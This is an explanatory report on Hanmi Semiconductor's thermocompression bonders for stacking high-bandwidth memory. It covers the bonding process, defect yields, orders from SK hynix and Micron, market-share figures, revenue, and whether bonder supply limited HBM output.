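# Hanmi Semiconductor's thermocompression bonders and the supply of high-bandwidth memory

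## How a thermocompression bonder stacks memory chips

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a vertical stack of several DRAM chips, the ordinary working memory of computers. HBM uses the same kind of memory cell as other DRAM but is faster because of its packaging, which puts the stack right next to the processor and connects the two with thousands of short parallel wires. Most AI processors depend on HBM. A thermocompression bonder, or TC bonder, builds the stack by placing one bare chip on top of another and joining the two with heat and pressure.

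Hanmi Semiconductor, a South Korean equipment maker, is the largest supplier of TC bonders for HBM. It was founded in 1980, according to The Asia Business Daily (2023), and builds its bonders in Incheon, west of Seoul. Choi, a reporter for the business site KED Global, writes that Hanmi has developed and produced HBM bonders since 2016 and made them its main business in 2023.

### The parts of an HBM stack

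A die is a single bare chip cut from a silicon wafer. Every HBM stack has a base die at the bottom, a logic chip that passes data between memory and processor, with four to sixteen DRAM dies on top of it. Vertical metal connections called through-silicon vias (TSVs) run through the dies. Microbumps, which are tiny solder-capped metal contacts on the underside of each die, meet copper pads on the die below. Once solder joins the bumps to the pads at every level, a signal can travel from the top die to the base die. The industry names stacks by their number of DRAM dies, so a stack with twelve is called 12-high.

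HBM4, the generation that memory makers now mass-produce, has 2,048 data connections per stack, each carrying up to 8 gigabits a second. Both figures come from Eitan's *Thermocompression Bonding with Active Oxide Removal*, a March 2026 white paper from ASMPT, a rival bonder maker. Together, the connections carry up to about 2 terabytes a second. A conventional graphics-memory chip has 32 data connections. A 16-high stack of the densest dies the standard allows stores 64 gigabytes.

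AI processors need this bandwidth because a language model keeps billions of numerical weights in memory, and the processor has to read many of them again for every piece of text it produces. If the weights arrive slowly, the arithmetic units sit idle. *A Study on the Advanced Chip to Wafer Stack*, by Lee, Park and fellow engineers at SK hynix, notes that the wide path also cuts delay and power use. SK hynix is a South Korean memory maker whose stacking process differs from everyone else's.

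### One die through the bonder

Much of the work comes before bonding. Pahwa, Ho and colleagues (2021) made a test stack that imitated HBM for *Machine-Learning Based Methodologies for 3D X-Ray Measurement, Characterization and Optimization*. They put copper pillars with tin-silver solder caps on a wafer. These bumps were 20 micrometres (µm) wide, with their centres 40 µm apart. They then thinned the wafer to 50 µm, less than the width of most human hairs. Next they plated copper pads on the thinned side, laminated a film over the bumps and cut the wafer into dies. A TC bonder stacked these on a logic wafer.

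For coarser connections, a factory can do without a TC bonder by tacking the chips onto a board and melting all the solder in an oven. *High Productivity Thermo-Compression Flip Chip Bonding*, a 2014 paper by Colosimo, Clauberg and colleagues from the equipment maker Kulicke & Soffa, explains why this method works poorly when bumps are closer together than about 100 µm. Chip and board expand by different amounts in the oven, which bends the package and strains the joints, and the molten solder becomes hard to control. Thin dies and stacks make both problems worse. A TC bonder applies heat from above to the die it is placing and keeps everything beneath that die comparatively cool.

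The same paper describes the bonding cycle in detail. The cycle starts with a wafer already cut into dies, which sticky tape holds in place. A picker lifts one die off the tape and hands it to the bondhead, the heated tool that does the joining. If the die carries a film, the bondhead must be no hotter than about 80 °C at this handover, or it could melt the film and leave it stuck to the picker. A die without film tolerates about 200 °C.

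A camera that looks both up and down then lines up the die with its target. The bondhead descends, slows just above the stack and touches down. With film, this last stretch needs particular care because the softened film has to flow and fill every gap before it sets. Next, the head presses on the die and heats it to around 280 °C, well above the solder's melting point of about 217 °C. ASMPT's Firebird bonder can apply 0.1 to 300 newtons (300 newtons is about the weight of 30 kilograms) and reach 400 °C, according to Eitan. Without film, the die briefly floats on liquid solder, and the bonder has to control its height very closely. Once the solder cools and solidifies, the head releases the die and returns for the next one. With film, which has largely cured by then, the head can release the die while still near its peak temperature.

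Placement accuracy varies by machine. A distributor's page for Hanmi bonders, DKSH's *HANMI*, lists an accuracy of 2 µm at three sigma, meaning that about 99.7% of placements fall within 2 µm of the target, with 1.5 µm as an option on some models. Eitan gives below 2 µm as the traditional value and below 0.8 µm as the aim for ASMPT's next machines. Semes, an equipment subsidiary of Samsung, rates its HBM bonder at ±1 µm, according to 권 (2026), in *HBM 쌓고 보이지 않는 먼지까지 잡는다…K반도체 장비 총출동 [현장]*, a report from a Seoul trade show. All of these figures are vendors' ratings. An error of 2 µm is a tenth of the width of the bumps in the 2021 test stack, and the margin for error shrinks as makers pack the bumps more tightly.

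Heating and cooling take up most of the time. In 2014 the temperature cycle alone lasted 7 to 15 seconds on the machines then for sale, and a bonder with two heads joined 300 to 400 dies an hour, so each head spent 18 to 24 seconds on a die. The heater that Colosimo and colleagues built warmed by 200 °C a second and cooled by more than 100 °C a second. It went from 60 °C to 280 °C and back in about 4 seconds, including one second at 280 °C. They also calculated a minimum cycle time for a process that swings only between 180 °C and 260 °C. Heating takes 80/200 = 0.4 seconds and cooling takes 80/100 = 0.8 seconds, for a total of 1.2 seconds. If the machine's movements take about as long again, two heads could join just over 3,000 dies an hour. A process with film joins far fewer, because the head has to cool much further before it takes the next die and must wait while the film cures.

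Later speed ratings vary widely. *Advanced Packaging Part 3*, from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, put an advanced TC bonder at 500 to 1,000 dies an hour and about $1.25 million, compared with 3,000 to 10,000 dies an hour and about $450,000 for a machine that only places chips for later bonding in an oven. Semes now advertises up to 6,000 dies an hour. A single head would have to bond a die every 0.6 seconds to reach that rate, half the thermal minimum from 2014, so the rating presumably covers several heads working in parallel, perhaps on a process with little heating. Hourly rates are therefore hard to interpret unless the vendor also states the process.

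Fast heating also matters for quality. When a bonder adds a die, heat spreads down the stack, and if it melts the joints below, the bonder can no longer control the gap between those dies. Colosimo and colleagues succeeded in stacking four thin dies without film only when they heated them at close to 200 °C a second. At about 100 °C a second, every attempt that made good joints at the top also melted some joints underneath.

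### TC-NCF and MR-MUF

According to the market research firm TrendForce, Samsung and the US company Micron stack HBM with thermocompression and non-conductive film (TC-NCF), while SK hynix uses mass reflow with moulded underfill (MR-MUF). Both processes are in volume production, and the bonder has to do very different things in each.

In TC-NCF, each die arrives with film on its underside. The bonder presses the die down, melts the solder and cures the film, which fills the gap beneath the die. A 12-high stack therefore needs twelve complete thermal cycles, one after another.

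MR-MUF moves most of the heating from the bonder to an oven. In the version Lee and colleagues describe, the bonder dips the bumps in flux, which cleans the solder, and sets the die on the stack without bonding pressure. The oven then melts all the joints at once, and a liquid moulding compound fills the 15 µm-high gaps and encases the stack. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* attributes SK hynix's higher productivity to replacing a full bonding step for every layer with one batch reflow and one moulding step.

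The split is less strict than the names suggest. In a conference talk summarised by Garrou (2018) in *Insights From Leading Edge*, Tom Strothmann of Kulicke & Soffa listed variants of the film process in which the machine only tacks the dies together and a later step bonds the whole stack. How long a die spends in the bonder depends on how much of the heating the factory does there.

MR-MUF also keeps the memory cooler, by 14 °C when Lee and colleagues compared 8-high stacks of both kinds under the same load. They credit its extra metal bumps, which carry heat away. Film limits the number of bumps because more bumps need more force, and too much force cracks the chips. The comparison is SK hynix's own, but Eitan agrees that film conducts heat poorly and adds that TC-NCF is slower and costs more. He lists TC-NCF's advantages as tighter bump spacing (below 20 µm), flatter thin dies and better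 control of the gap. MR-MUF is prone to warping and uneven gaps when the full stack heats up. ASMPT is promoting its own process for tall stacks, so it has a reason to emphasize the limits of both, though SK hynix's paper also reports the warping.

SK hynix buys TC bonders for its taller stacks, although SemiAnalysis describes the company as having sidestepped thermocompression. SK hynix used TC-NCF up to HBM2 and introduced MR-MUF with HBM2E in 2019. For its 12-high HBM3 of 2023, it had to make the dies 40% thinner than in the 8-high product, and they warped. It responded with Advanced MR-MUF, which applies a brief burst of high heat to each die as it joins the stack. The burst fuses the bumps to thin pads on the die below and holds the new die flat. A TC bonder does this by aligning the die and heating it in place, as in TC-NCF but for less time. SK hynix does not say how long the burst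 lasts, so the time saved per die compared with TC-NCF remains unclear.

### Faults and how they compound

Misaligned bumps, unjoined solder, voids in the filling and warped dies cause much of the trouble in stacking. These faults are hard to find because the joints are buried between layers of silicon. Pahwa and colleagues used a 3D X-ray microscope to look for unjoined solder, voids and misalignment without cutting their stacks open.

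Warping causes many of the unjoined bumps. A bent die lifts some of its bumps off the pads, so the solder melts without touching them. In SK hynix's 8-high stacks, every joint formed properly as long as the memory dies bent by no more than 20 µm in either direction at 220 °C. Failures clustered at the bottom, where the first memory die meets the base, and at the top, where the last die is thicker than the rest. Neighbouring dies on a wafer tend to bend alike, so their bends add up when they are stacked together. Lee and colleagues then spread neighbours across different stacks, which made the bends partly cancel and raised the tolerance to 30 µm.

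Voids have different causes in each process. In MR-MUF, they form after the bonder has finished, when the moulding compound traps air. Lee and colleagues at first found voids 200 µm across under the centre of most chips, then cut the void rate to as low as zero by turning the wafer face down and lining up the compound with the chip centres. With film, the bonder has to prevent voids by controlling its descent and heat so that the film fills the gap. Too much film squeezes out past the edge of a thin die and can foul the bondhead.

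More layers leave less room for each die. SK hynix's 8-high stack was 720 µm tall including its base, an average of 80 µm for each die and its gap. The HBM4 standard allows 775 µm, according to Evertiq's *HANMI Semiconductor launches TC BONDER 4 for HBM4*. A 16-high stack of that height has about 46 µm for each die and its gap.

The faults also multiply. If each bond succeeds with probability p, and the bonds fail independently, a stack of n dies has no bad bond with probability pⁿ. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 99.5% of bonds succeed. Then:

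| Stack height | Calculation | Stacks with no bad bond |
|---|---|---|
| 8-high | 0.995⁸ | 96.1% |
| 12-high | 0.995¹² | 94.2% |
| 16-high | 0.995¹⁶ | 92.3% |

One bad bond in 200 would thus spoil nearly 6% of 12-high stacks, wasting the good dies in them unless the maker can repair the fault. Raising the success rate to 99.9% would lift the 16-high figure to 98.4%, which helps explain why memory makers pay for small gains in precision. These figures assume that bonds fail independently, but SK hynix's experience with neighbouring dies shows that they do not. Bonding is also only one source of loss, and TrendForce calls TSV yield a critical bottleneck at 12 and 16 layers.

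### Hanmi's machines

Hanmi began developing a TC bonder for HBM with SK hynix in 2015 (박, 2026, *한미반도체, 3분기 영업익 34% 증가…SK하이닉스 감사패도*). In 2017 their Dual TC Bonder won them a joint IR52 Jang Young-sil Award, a South Korean prize for new industrial products. According to the same article, which draws on Hanmi's own announcement, the machine was about twice as productive as earlier equipment, though the article does not name that equipment. Semes won the same prize in 2025 for a bonder that serves the film process, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Semes' TC Bonder for HBM Wins Prestigious IR52 Jang Young Sil Award*.

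Hanmi then released new versions as HBM changed. It began supplying the hMR Dual TC Bonder 1.0 for HBM3 in 2022, according to Park's *Hanmi Semiconductor Launches Essential Process Equipment for HBM3*. The Griffin, which Hanmi called its third-generation model, followed in 2023, and the Tiger in 2024. By then, Hanmi was selling different models to suit different customers' specifications, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Launches 'Dual TC Bonder Tiger'*. DKSH's page says some Hanmi bonders have four bonding heads and "quadruple" productivity, again without giving a baseline.

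Hanmi launched the TC Bonder 4, its machine for HBM4, in May 2025. HBM4 makers could keep using microbumps and TC bonders because JEDEC, which sets memory standards, relaxed the height limit to 775 µm. Some in the industry had expected HBM4 to need hybrid bonding, which joins dies copper to copper without microbumps. In July 2025, The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Begins Production of 'TC Bonder 4' for HBM4* reported Hanmi's claims that the new model is more precise than its predecessors, makes the finished stack more stable and has better software. Hanmi's chairman, Kwak Dong Shin, also claims a significant lead over competitors in productivity and precision. These claims come only from Hanmi, and the launch announcement gave no figures for productivity or precision.

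Even less is public about the TC Bonder 4.5 Griffin, which SK hynix ordered in June 2026 for HBM4 production. *한미반도체, 442억 SK하이닉스 HBM4 본딩 장비 수주* (권, 2026) describes it as an upgrade of the TC Bonder 4 but gives no figures for its speed or accuracy.

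## Who buys Hanmi's bonders, and how much of the market it holds

SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the world's HBM. Hanmi sells bonders to SK hynix, its main bonder customer until 2024, and to Micron, which took that place in 2025. Samsung relies on other suppliers, including its subsidiary Semes. Hanmi has reportedly sold bonders in China too, though there is little public information about how many.

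### SK hynix

Hanmi has supplied SK hynix from HBM2 through HBM4, according to *곽동신 한미반도체 회장, HBM 장비 혁신 주도⋯3년 연속 매출 신기록 가시권* (권, 2026). For many years it was in effect the only supplier (권, 2026, *한미반도체 VS 한화세미텍, TC본더 특허분쟁 조정 돌입…재판 연기*). The business was small until demand for AI processors took off. The broker DS Investment & Securities put Hanmi's 2023 bonder sales at about 10 billion won, roughly $7 million, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Rises on Expectations of Increased Demand for HBM TC Bonder*.

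Orders had started to grow much faster by then. On 1 September 2023 Hanmi announced its largest order yet, for a model called the Dragon (The Asia Business Daily, *Hanmi Semiconductor "Essential Equipment Sales Expected to Increase 10-Fold with HBM Growth"*, 2023). A larger order, for the Griffin, followed in October (The Asia Business Daily, *Hanmi Semiconductor Secures Order for Next-Generation HBM TC Bonder*). The next record order came in February 2024 (The Asia Business Daily, *Largest Scale Since Company Founding Based on Single Criteria*, 2024). SK hynix placed a smaller order in March (Hwang, *Hanmi Semiconductor wins $16 mn HBM equipment order from SK Hynix*, 2024), and in June it signed a contract worth 94% of Hanmi's 2023 sales (Hwang, *Hanmi Semiconductor wins $110 mn HBM equipment order from SK Hynix*, 2024).

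These five orders came to 358.7 billion won in just over nine months. The 2025 orders were far smaller; The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Places 9.7 Billion Won TC Bonder Order with Hanmi Semiconductor* lists them.

| Date | SK hynix order (billion won) | Equipment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2023 | 41.6 | Dual TC Bonder 1.0 Dragon | The Asia Business Daily |
| 4 October 2023 | about 60 | Dual TC Bonder Griffin | The Asia Business Daily |
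| 2 February 2024 | 86.0 | Dual TC Bonder Griffin | The Asia Business Daily |
| 22 March 2024 | 21.5 | Dual TC Bonder Griffin | Hwang |
| 7 June 2024 | 149.9 | Dual TC Bonder Griffin | Hwang |
| January 2025 | 10.8 | HBM equipment | The Asia Business Daily |
| May 2025 | 42.8 (with tax) | HBM equipment | The Asia Business Daily |
| November 2025 | 1.6 | Bonder-related equipment | The Asia Business Daily |
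| 14 January 2026 | 9.65 (without tax) | TC bonder, probably the TC Bonder 4 | The Asia Business Daily |
| 8 June 2026 | 44.2 | TC Bonder 4.5 Griffin | 권 |

The 2025 orders add up to 55.2 billion won, about a fifth of what SK hynix ordered in the first half of 2024. One reason is that SK hynix, which had used only Hanmi's machines for 12-high HBM3E, took on Hanwha Semitech as a second supplier in March 2025. It ordered 80.5 billion won of bonders from Hanwha that year, more than from Hanmi.

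SK hynix was also spending less overall. 권 writes that SK hynix already owned more HBM bonders than any other company and became cautious about adding equipment in the second half of 2025. An analyst at the broker LS Securities added that Nvidia had delayed HBM4 production, and the equipment orders that went with it, by raising the speed it wanted for each HBM4 connection from 8 to 10 gigabits a second (차 (2025), in *3Q25 Preview*).

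The June 2026 order was nearly as large as all of SK hynix's orders from Hanmi in 2025. Its delivery period ran to 2 September, and Hanmi had reportedly tuned the machine to SK hynix's HBM4 line, according to *한미반도체, SK하이닉스와 442억원 규모 HBM4용 TC본더 공급 계약* (장, 2026). Hong (2026), in *Hanmi Semiconductor wins 44.2 billion won HBM4 bonder order*, calculates that the order would cover 14 or 15 machines at roughly 3 billion won each.

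Hanmi says it has sold SK hynix about 600 billion won of TC bonders and other equipment over the past ten years, 박 reports. The contracts in the table add up to about 468 billion won. More than three quarters of the ten-year total therefore seems to come from orders placed since September 2023, although the comparison is approximate because some of the contract amounts include tax.

### Micron and the shift abroad

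Hanmi disclosed its first HBM bonder order from Micron in April 2024. The order was for the Griffin model and was worth 22.6 billion won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Signs TC Bonder Contract for HBM with US Micron*.

Information on later volumes comes mainly from press reports. In April 2025 the trade publication The Elec reported that Micron had ordered around 50 bonders, well above the dozens that Hanmi had shipped to it in 2024 (TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Reportedly Sees Strong TC Bonder Demand from Micron, Chinese Clients* (2025)). If Micron paid 3 billion won per machine, as SK hynix did, the order was worth about 150 billion won, nearly three times what SK hynix ordered from Hanmi in all of 2025. That July, Hanmi reported that Micron's demand for equipment exceeded SK hynix's, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Micron Sweeps Up TC Bonders"...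 Korean Memory HBM Leadership Under Threat* (2025).

Company filings give a poor picture of such sales, partly because of South Korea's disclosure rule. A company on the main Seoul exchange must disclose a single supply contract only if it is worth at least 5% of the previous year's revenue (이, 2026, *한미반도체, 대만 파운드리 기업에 패키징 장비 대량 공급…양산 라인 확보*). For Hanmi in 2026, the threshold is about 28.8 billion won. Based on its 2023 revenue, it would have been only about 8 billion won, so Hanmi no longer has to disclose an order the size of Micron's first. It still announces some contracts below the threshold, including SK hynix's order for 1.6 billion won. A list of disclosed contracts may therefore make SK hynix look like a larger customer, relative to Micron, than it is.

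Customers outside South Korea accounted for about 41% of Hanmi's sales in 2024 and 90% in the first quarter of 2025. LS Securities uses sales to Taiwan to track an unnamed North American customer. This is almost certainly Micron, since it makes memory in Taiwan. The broker's report *Logic향 하이브리드 본더 시장 진출* (차, 2025) puts Taiwan's share of Hanmi's sales at 40% in the first quarter of 2025 and 63% in the second.

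Taiwan's share is only a rough measure of Micron's. It leaves out any machines Hanmi ships to Micron's plants elsewhere, and it can include sales to other Taiwanese customers. It has probably become less reliable since 2026, when a Taiwanese chip manufacturer, also unnamed, began buying Hanmi bonders for 2.5D packaging, which mounts processors and memory side by side on a shared base. That order is reportedly for at least ten machines and falls just under the disclosure threshold.

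Exports averaged more than 72% of Hanmi's sales over the past 15 years, according to *한미반도체, 3분기 영업익 908억원 전년比 34%↑..."3년 연속 최대 매출"* (장, 2026). The exception was 2024, when SK hynix's orders pushed the domestic share up to about 59%. Foreign sales appear to be more profitable. *2Q25 Preview* (임, 2025), an analyst's note from Eugene Investment & Securities, linked the rising share of sales outside South Korea to bonder customers who offered better prices and margins.

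### Revenue and margins

Hanmi's revenue rose from 159.0 billion won in 2023 to 558.9 billion in 2024. In 2025 it grew only 3.2%, and operating profit fell 1.6% (Digital Today, 2026). The first quarter of 2026 was one of its weakest in years, but the second brought in more revenue than any earlier quarter (Kim, 2026).

| Period | Revenue (billion won) | Operating profit (billion won) | Operating margin | Source |
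|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 576.7 | 251.4 | 43.6% | Digital Today |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 83.0 | 27.6 | 33.3% | Digital Today |
| First quarter of 2026 | 50.9 | 8.5 | 16.6% | Hong |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 251.2 | 130.3 | 51.9% | Kim |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 181.0 | 90.8 | 50.2% | 박 |

Much of this unevenness comes from timing. Hong attributes the weak first quarter of 2026 to late orders and late booking of revenue while customers switched to HBM4. Hanmi says some third-quarter revenue also moved into the fourth. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 483.1 billion won, slightly below 493.7 billion in the same months of 2025. Hanmi expects a third straight year of record revenue, which would require more than about 94 billion won in the fourth quarter.

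Timing also makes it hard to work out how much of Hanmi's revenue comes from SK hynix. SK hynix's 2025 orders equal about 9.6% of Hanmi's 2025 revenue, but orders and revenue fall in different periods. In the second half of 2023, SK hynix ordered 101.2 billion won of bonders, about ten times DS Investment's estimate of Hanmi's bonder sales for the whole year, so Hanmi must have recorded most of the revenue from those orders in 2024. Some of its 2025 revenue from SK hynix may likewise come from 2024 orders, and undisclosed contracts could add more.

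Hanmi's revenue from the start of 2023 to September 2026 was about 1,778 billion won. Even if SK hynix had paid the entire 600 billion won from ten years of sales in that period, it would have provided only about a third of Hanmi's revenue. The true share must be lower, because SK hynix was already buying bonders before 2023.

Hanmi's revenue also includes machines that aren't used for stacking. LS Securities estimated that bonders made up about 72% of sales in the second quarter of 2025. Hanmi's other main product, the Micro Saw & Vision Placement machine, cuts finished chip packages apart, then cleans, inspects and sorts them. Hanmi credits both products for its record quarter in 2026, so growth in total revenue doesn't reliably show how many bonders it sells.

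### What the market-share figures measure

Hanmi's most widely quoted market share is 71.2%, a figure from the research firm TechInsights that Hanmi published in December 2025 (The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Secures 71% Global Market Share in TC Bonders This Year* (2025)). It is Hanmi's share of revenue from HBM bonders in the first three quarters of 2025, when Hanmi took in $247.7 million. Semes followed with 13.1%, and ASMPT and Yamaha Robotics had 5.6% each. These figures imply a total market of about $348 million for the period.

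The four companies' shares leave 4.5%, or about $16 million, for all other makers. That is surprisingly little, since SK hynix's orders from Hanwha in March and May 2025 were worth about $54 million. Either Hanwha booked most of that revenue later or TechInsights did not count it. Including the full value of those orders would cut Hanmi's share to a little over 60%. In May 2024, DS Investment made a similar estimate of about 65% or more of the whole HBM bonder market, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Maintains Competitiveness After HBM4*.

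Hanmi has also claimed a share of over 90%, but only for bonders used on 12-high HBM3E. TrendForce cites a 90% figure from the Chosun Daily newspaper for HBM3E as a whole. Hanmi's narrower claim fits the period when SK hynix used only Hanmi's machines for its 12-high product, but it may not hold for HBM4.

These figures don't show how much each memory maker depends on Hanmi, but LS Securities estimated Hanmi's share of bonders at individual customers in October 2025. It put the share at 90% for the North American customer in both 2025 and 2026, and at 50% for SK hynix in 2025, rising to 60% in 2026. These are forecasts by a broker that follows Hanmi's shares, and the 2025 figure for SK hynix looks high compared with that year's orders. Late in 2025 SK hynix also ordered seven bonders from ASMPT for an estimated 30 billion won, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Places HBM4 TC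 Bonder Order With ASMPT* (2025). With that order added to those from Hanmi and Hanwha, Hanmi's share of the total is about a third. LS may have counted deliveries instead, which would include machines ordered earlier.

Hanmi's overall share also depends on which memory makers are buying. Micron bought heavily in 2025, mostly from Hanmi, which kept Hanmi's share high while Hanmi was losing business at SK hynix. If Samsung had bought more bonders from Semes that year, Hanmi's share would have fallen without any customer changing supplier.

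Revenue shares also cover only new machines. SK hynix still has the Hanmi bonders it ordered in 2023 and 2024, and Hanmi runs support offices near SK hynix's plants in Icheon and Cheongju. To keep its existing lines running, SK hynix may depend on Hanmi more than its recent orders suggest.

### Samsung

When Micron's first order became public in April 2024, Samsung was the only one of the three large memory makers not using Hanmi's bonder for HBM3E. That November, Hanmi still named only SK hynix and Micron as its main HBM bonder customers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Stands Tall in the HBM Kingdom... 'Unsung Hero' Hanmi Semiconductor* (2024). Samsung's film process does not explain its absence, because Micron uses Hanmi's bonders for the same process.

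Samsung has an in-house supplier of bonders, Semes. Semes sold about $46 million of them in the first three quarters of 2025, which was 13.1% of the market and less than a fifth of Hanmi's bonder revenue. Those sales are a poor measure of how much HBM Samsung makes, since Samsung can keep using machines it already owns. The published TechInsights ranking does not break down sales by buyer, so it is unclear how much Samsung bought from ASMPT, Yamaha Robotics or others.

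In October 2026 Samsung Electro-Mechanics, a Samsung affiliate that makes electronic components and the boards that chips sit on, ordered 24.5 billion won of package-cutting machines from Hanmi (권 (2026), in *한미반도체, 삼성전기서 245억 장비 수주…첫 대형 발주*). The order included no TC bonders.

### China and export rules

Hanmi supplied TC bonders to Chinese customers in 2024, according to industry sources cited in TrendForce's *Memory Boom in China Reportedly Spurs Opportunities for Korean Makers Hanmi, SEMES* (2025). In April 2025 the South Korean outlet Money Today reported that bonder orders from China were rising as Chinese memory makers expanded production of HBM2, a much older generation than HBM4.

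A month later EE Times China reported that Hanmi had told Chinese customers it would stop shipping TC bonders to them. TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Rumored to Halt TC Bonder Exports to China* (2025) treated the report as unconfirmed. In July the Eugene analyst still counted China among Hanmi's markets but warned that trading conditions there could worsen as the technology advanced.

The sums were probably modest by then. LS Securities expected South Korea and China together to provide only 10–20% of Hanmi's sales in the second quarter of 2025 (차 (2025), in *해외고객사 중심 확대 전략 유효*), or at most about 35 billion won. In February 2026, however, Hanmi planned to sell new bonders for packaging AI processors to Chinese and Taiwanese companies, Digital Today reported.

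It is unclear whether US or South Korean export rules cover TC bonders, and none of these reports cites a rule that does. TrendForce connects the rumoured halt with talk that Washington might tighten controls on Chinese HBM production, but leaves open whether the US had pressured Hanmi. Whether the rules apply could differ between models, so each model's specifications would need to be checked against the US Commerce Control List and South Korea's list of strategic items.

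## Whether bonder supply has held back HBM output

Hanmi's market share does not show whether memory makers could get enough bonders. In 2025 they probably could, because Hanmi appears to have sold fewer machines than it could build while customers postponed orders. Supply was tighter in the first half of 2024, when orders may have matched or exceeded Hanmi's capacity. Even then, analysts mostly blamed other production steps for the limits on HBM growth.

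### How many bonders HBM production needs

The number of bonders a factory needs depends on how many dies it stacks and how quickly each machine joins them:

machines needed = (good stacks per month × dies per stack) ÷ (bonds per machine-hour × working hours per month × share of stacks that are good)

Suppose, for illustration, that a memory maker wants one million 12-high stacks a month, enough for 125,000 processors with eight stacks each. Each bonder joins 720 dies an hour and runs 80% of the time, or 576 hours a month. If every stack is good, the maker needs 12,000,000 ÷ (720 × 576), or about 29 bonders. The assumed speed is within SemiAnalysis's 2022 range of 500 to 1,000 dies an hour.

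| One million good stacks a month | Bonds per machine-hour | Machines needed |
|---|---|---|
| 12-high | 720 | 29 |
| 16-high | 720 | 39 |
| 12-high, bond time doubled | 360 | 58 |
| 12-high, fast end of the 2022 range | 1,000 | 21 |
| 12-high, slow end of the 2022 range | 500 | 42 |
| 12-high, 1% of bonds fail | 720 | 33 |

The last row assumes a success rate of 99% per layer, a figure SemiAnalysis uses to illustrate stacking losses. At that rate, about 89% of 12-high stacks are good, and the maker needs four more machines to make up for the defective ones. SemiAnalysis says real losses rise faster with height because slight unevenness that is harmless in one layer can add up to a fault over many.

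Bonding speed has the largest effect on how many bonders a manufacturer needs, so Samsung and Micron, whose film process is slower, probably need more machines than SK hynix for the same output.

### Hanmi's capacity and delivery times

Hanmi converted its third factory in Incheon to bonder production in August 2023. Its clean room had space to assemble and test about 50 machines at a time, according to Evertiq's *Hanmi opens new plant to boost output of dual TC bonders*. By July 2024 Hanmi could build 22 TC bonders a month, or 264 a year, and it planned to reach 35 a month, or 420 a year, in 2025 by adding 20 billion won of machinery for making core components, according to the Asia Business Daily's *'HBM Boom' Equipment Sales Surge*. That November the Asia Business Daily still reported capacity of 264 a year. It is unclear whether Hanmi ever reached 35 a month, so 22 is the safer figure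 to use for 2025.

Even 22 machines a month would add a lot of capacity, according to the formula. At 720 bonds an hour, those 22 machines would let Hanmi's customers make another 760,000 12-high stacks every month. At 300 bonds an hour, the low end of the range for two-headed machines in 2014, they would add about 317,000.

Hanmi expected the 2025 expansion to significantly shorten the wait between order and delivery, according to KED Global's *Hanmi Semiconductor eyes $1.5 billion sales in 2026* (2024). So customers in mid-2024 were probably waiting longer than they wanted, though Hanmi did not say how long. Later deliveries were fairly quick. DIGITIMES's *SK Hynix weighs TCB suppliers* reports that SK hynix's May 2025 orders from Hanmi and Hanwha were close to their final delivery deadline while the two companies were still competing for orders for the second half of that year. SK hynix's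 June 2026 order allowed about 12 weeks for delivery.

Twelve weeks is short compared with the time it takes to make HBM. A 2024 TrendForce release, republished by the hardware site TechPowerUp, put that time at more than two quarters from the start of a wafer to final packaging. In principle, a memory maker could start the wafers, then order the bonder, and still have the machine before the dies were ready to stack.

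### Price per machine

Hanmi does not publish its prices, so the estimate of about 3 billion won per machine in SK hynix's June 2026 order is rough. SK hynix paid more for rival machines. Twelve Hanwha bonders cost 42 billion won, or 3.5 billion each, according to TrendForce, and seven ASMPT bonders are estimated to have cost about 4.3 billion each.

Older Hanmi machines were probably cheaper. According to TrendForce, The Elec reported in spring 2025 that Hanmi had raised its prices for SK hynix by 25–28%. If 3 billion won is the price after that rise, the earlier price was about 2.4 billion. It could have been lower still, since the machine SK hynix ordered in 2026 was a newer model. SemiAnalysis gives a 2022 price of $1.25 million, about 1.85 billion won at the 2025 exchange rate.

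### Tight supply in 2024

Bonders were most likely to have been scarce from January to June 2024, when SK hynix and Micron placed disclosed orders with Hanmi worth 280 billion won. Hanmi could build 132 bonders in six months. The orders would amount to 140 machines at 2 billion won each, slightly more than Hanmi could build, but only 93 at 3 billion won each.

Micron had been buying bonders from the Japanese company Shinkawa, and added Hanmi because Shinkawa was fully occupied with its largest customer, according to TrendForce's *ASMPT Reportedly Provided Demo TC Bonder to Micron for HBM Production* (2024). This is fairly direct evidence of tight supply, but it also shows that Micron could turn to another supplier. Samsung did not need Hanmi's output. Semes had delivered nearly 100 TC bonders over the previous year, according to industry sources in TrendForce's *Rising HBM Production by Samsung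 and SK Hynix Energizes Korea's TC Bonder* (2024).

It is harder to show that late bonders delayed HBM. In a 2023 release republished by TechPowerUp, TrendForce forecast that HBM supply, measured in bits, would grow by 105% in 2024. It cited the time memory makers needed to expand their TSV lines, including the time to deliver and test equipment. Late bonders could have added to that time, but TrendForce did not single them out. It attributed the tight HBM supply of 2024 to large dies, low yields and long production times, without mentioning late bonders.

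### Spare capacity in 2025

Hanmi expected 2025 to be far busier than it was. In July 2024 Kwak, who then ran the company as vice chairman, raised its 2024 sales target for the second time and set much higher targets for 2025 and 2026, KED Global reported.

| Year | Target set in July 2024 (billion won) | Actual revenue (billion won) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 650 | 558.9 |
| 2025 | 1,200 | 576.7 |
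| 2026 | 2,000 | 483.1 in the first nine months |

Brokers were also too optimistic. Hyundai Motor Securities expected Hanmi to reach 1 trillion won easily in 2025, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor, Steady Orders for HBM TC Bonder*. Even in mid-2025, 임 forecast 798 billion won and 차 forecast 736 billion.

Hanmi could have missed its target because demand was weak or because it could not build enough machines, and comparing sales with capacity helps distinguish the two. Its TC bonder revenue for the first nine months of 2025 was about 366 billion won, according to The Asia Business Daily. That equals sales of 122 machines at 3 billion won each or 183 at 2 billion. At 22 a month, Hanmi could have built 198, so it used between 62% and 92% of its capacity. If it had expanded to 35 a month, the range would be 39% to 58%.

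The main weakness of this estimate is the uncertain price. At an average price of 1.85 billion won, SemiAnalysis's 2022 figure, Hanmi would have sold 198 machines and had no spare capacity. Revenue may also include spare parts or upgrades, and Hanmi's capacity figure may assume a particular mix of models.

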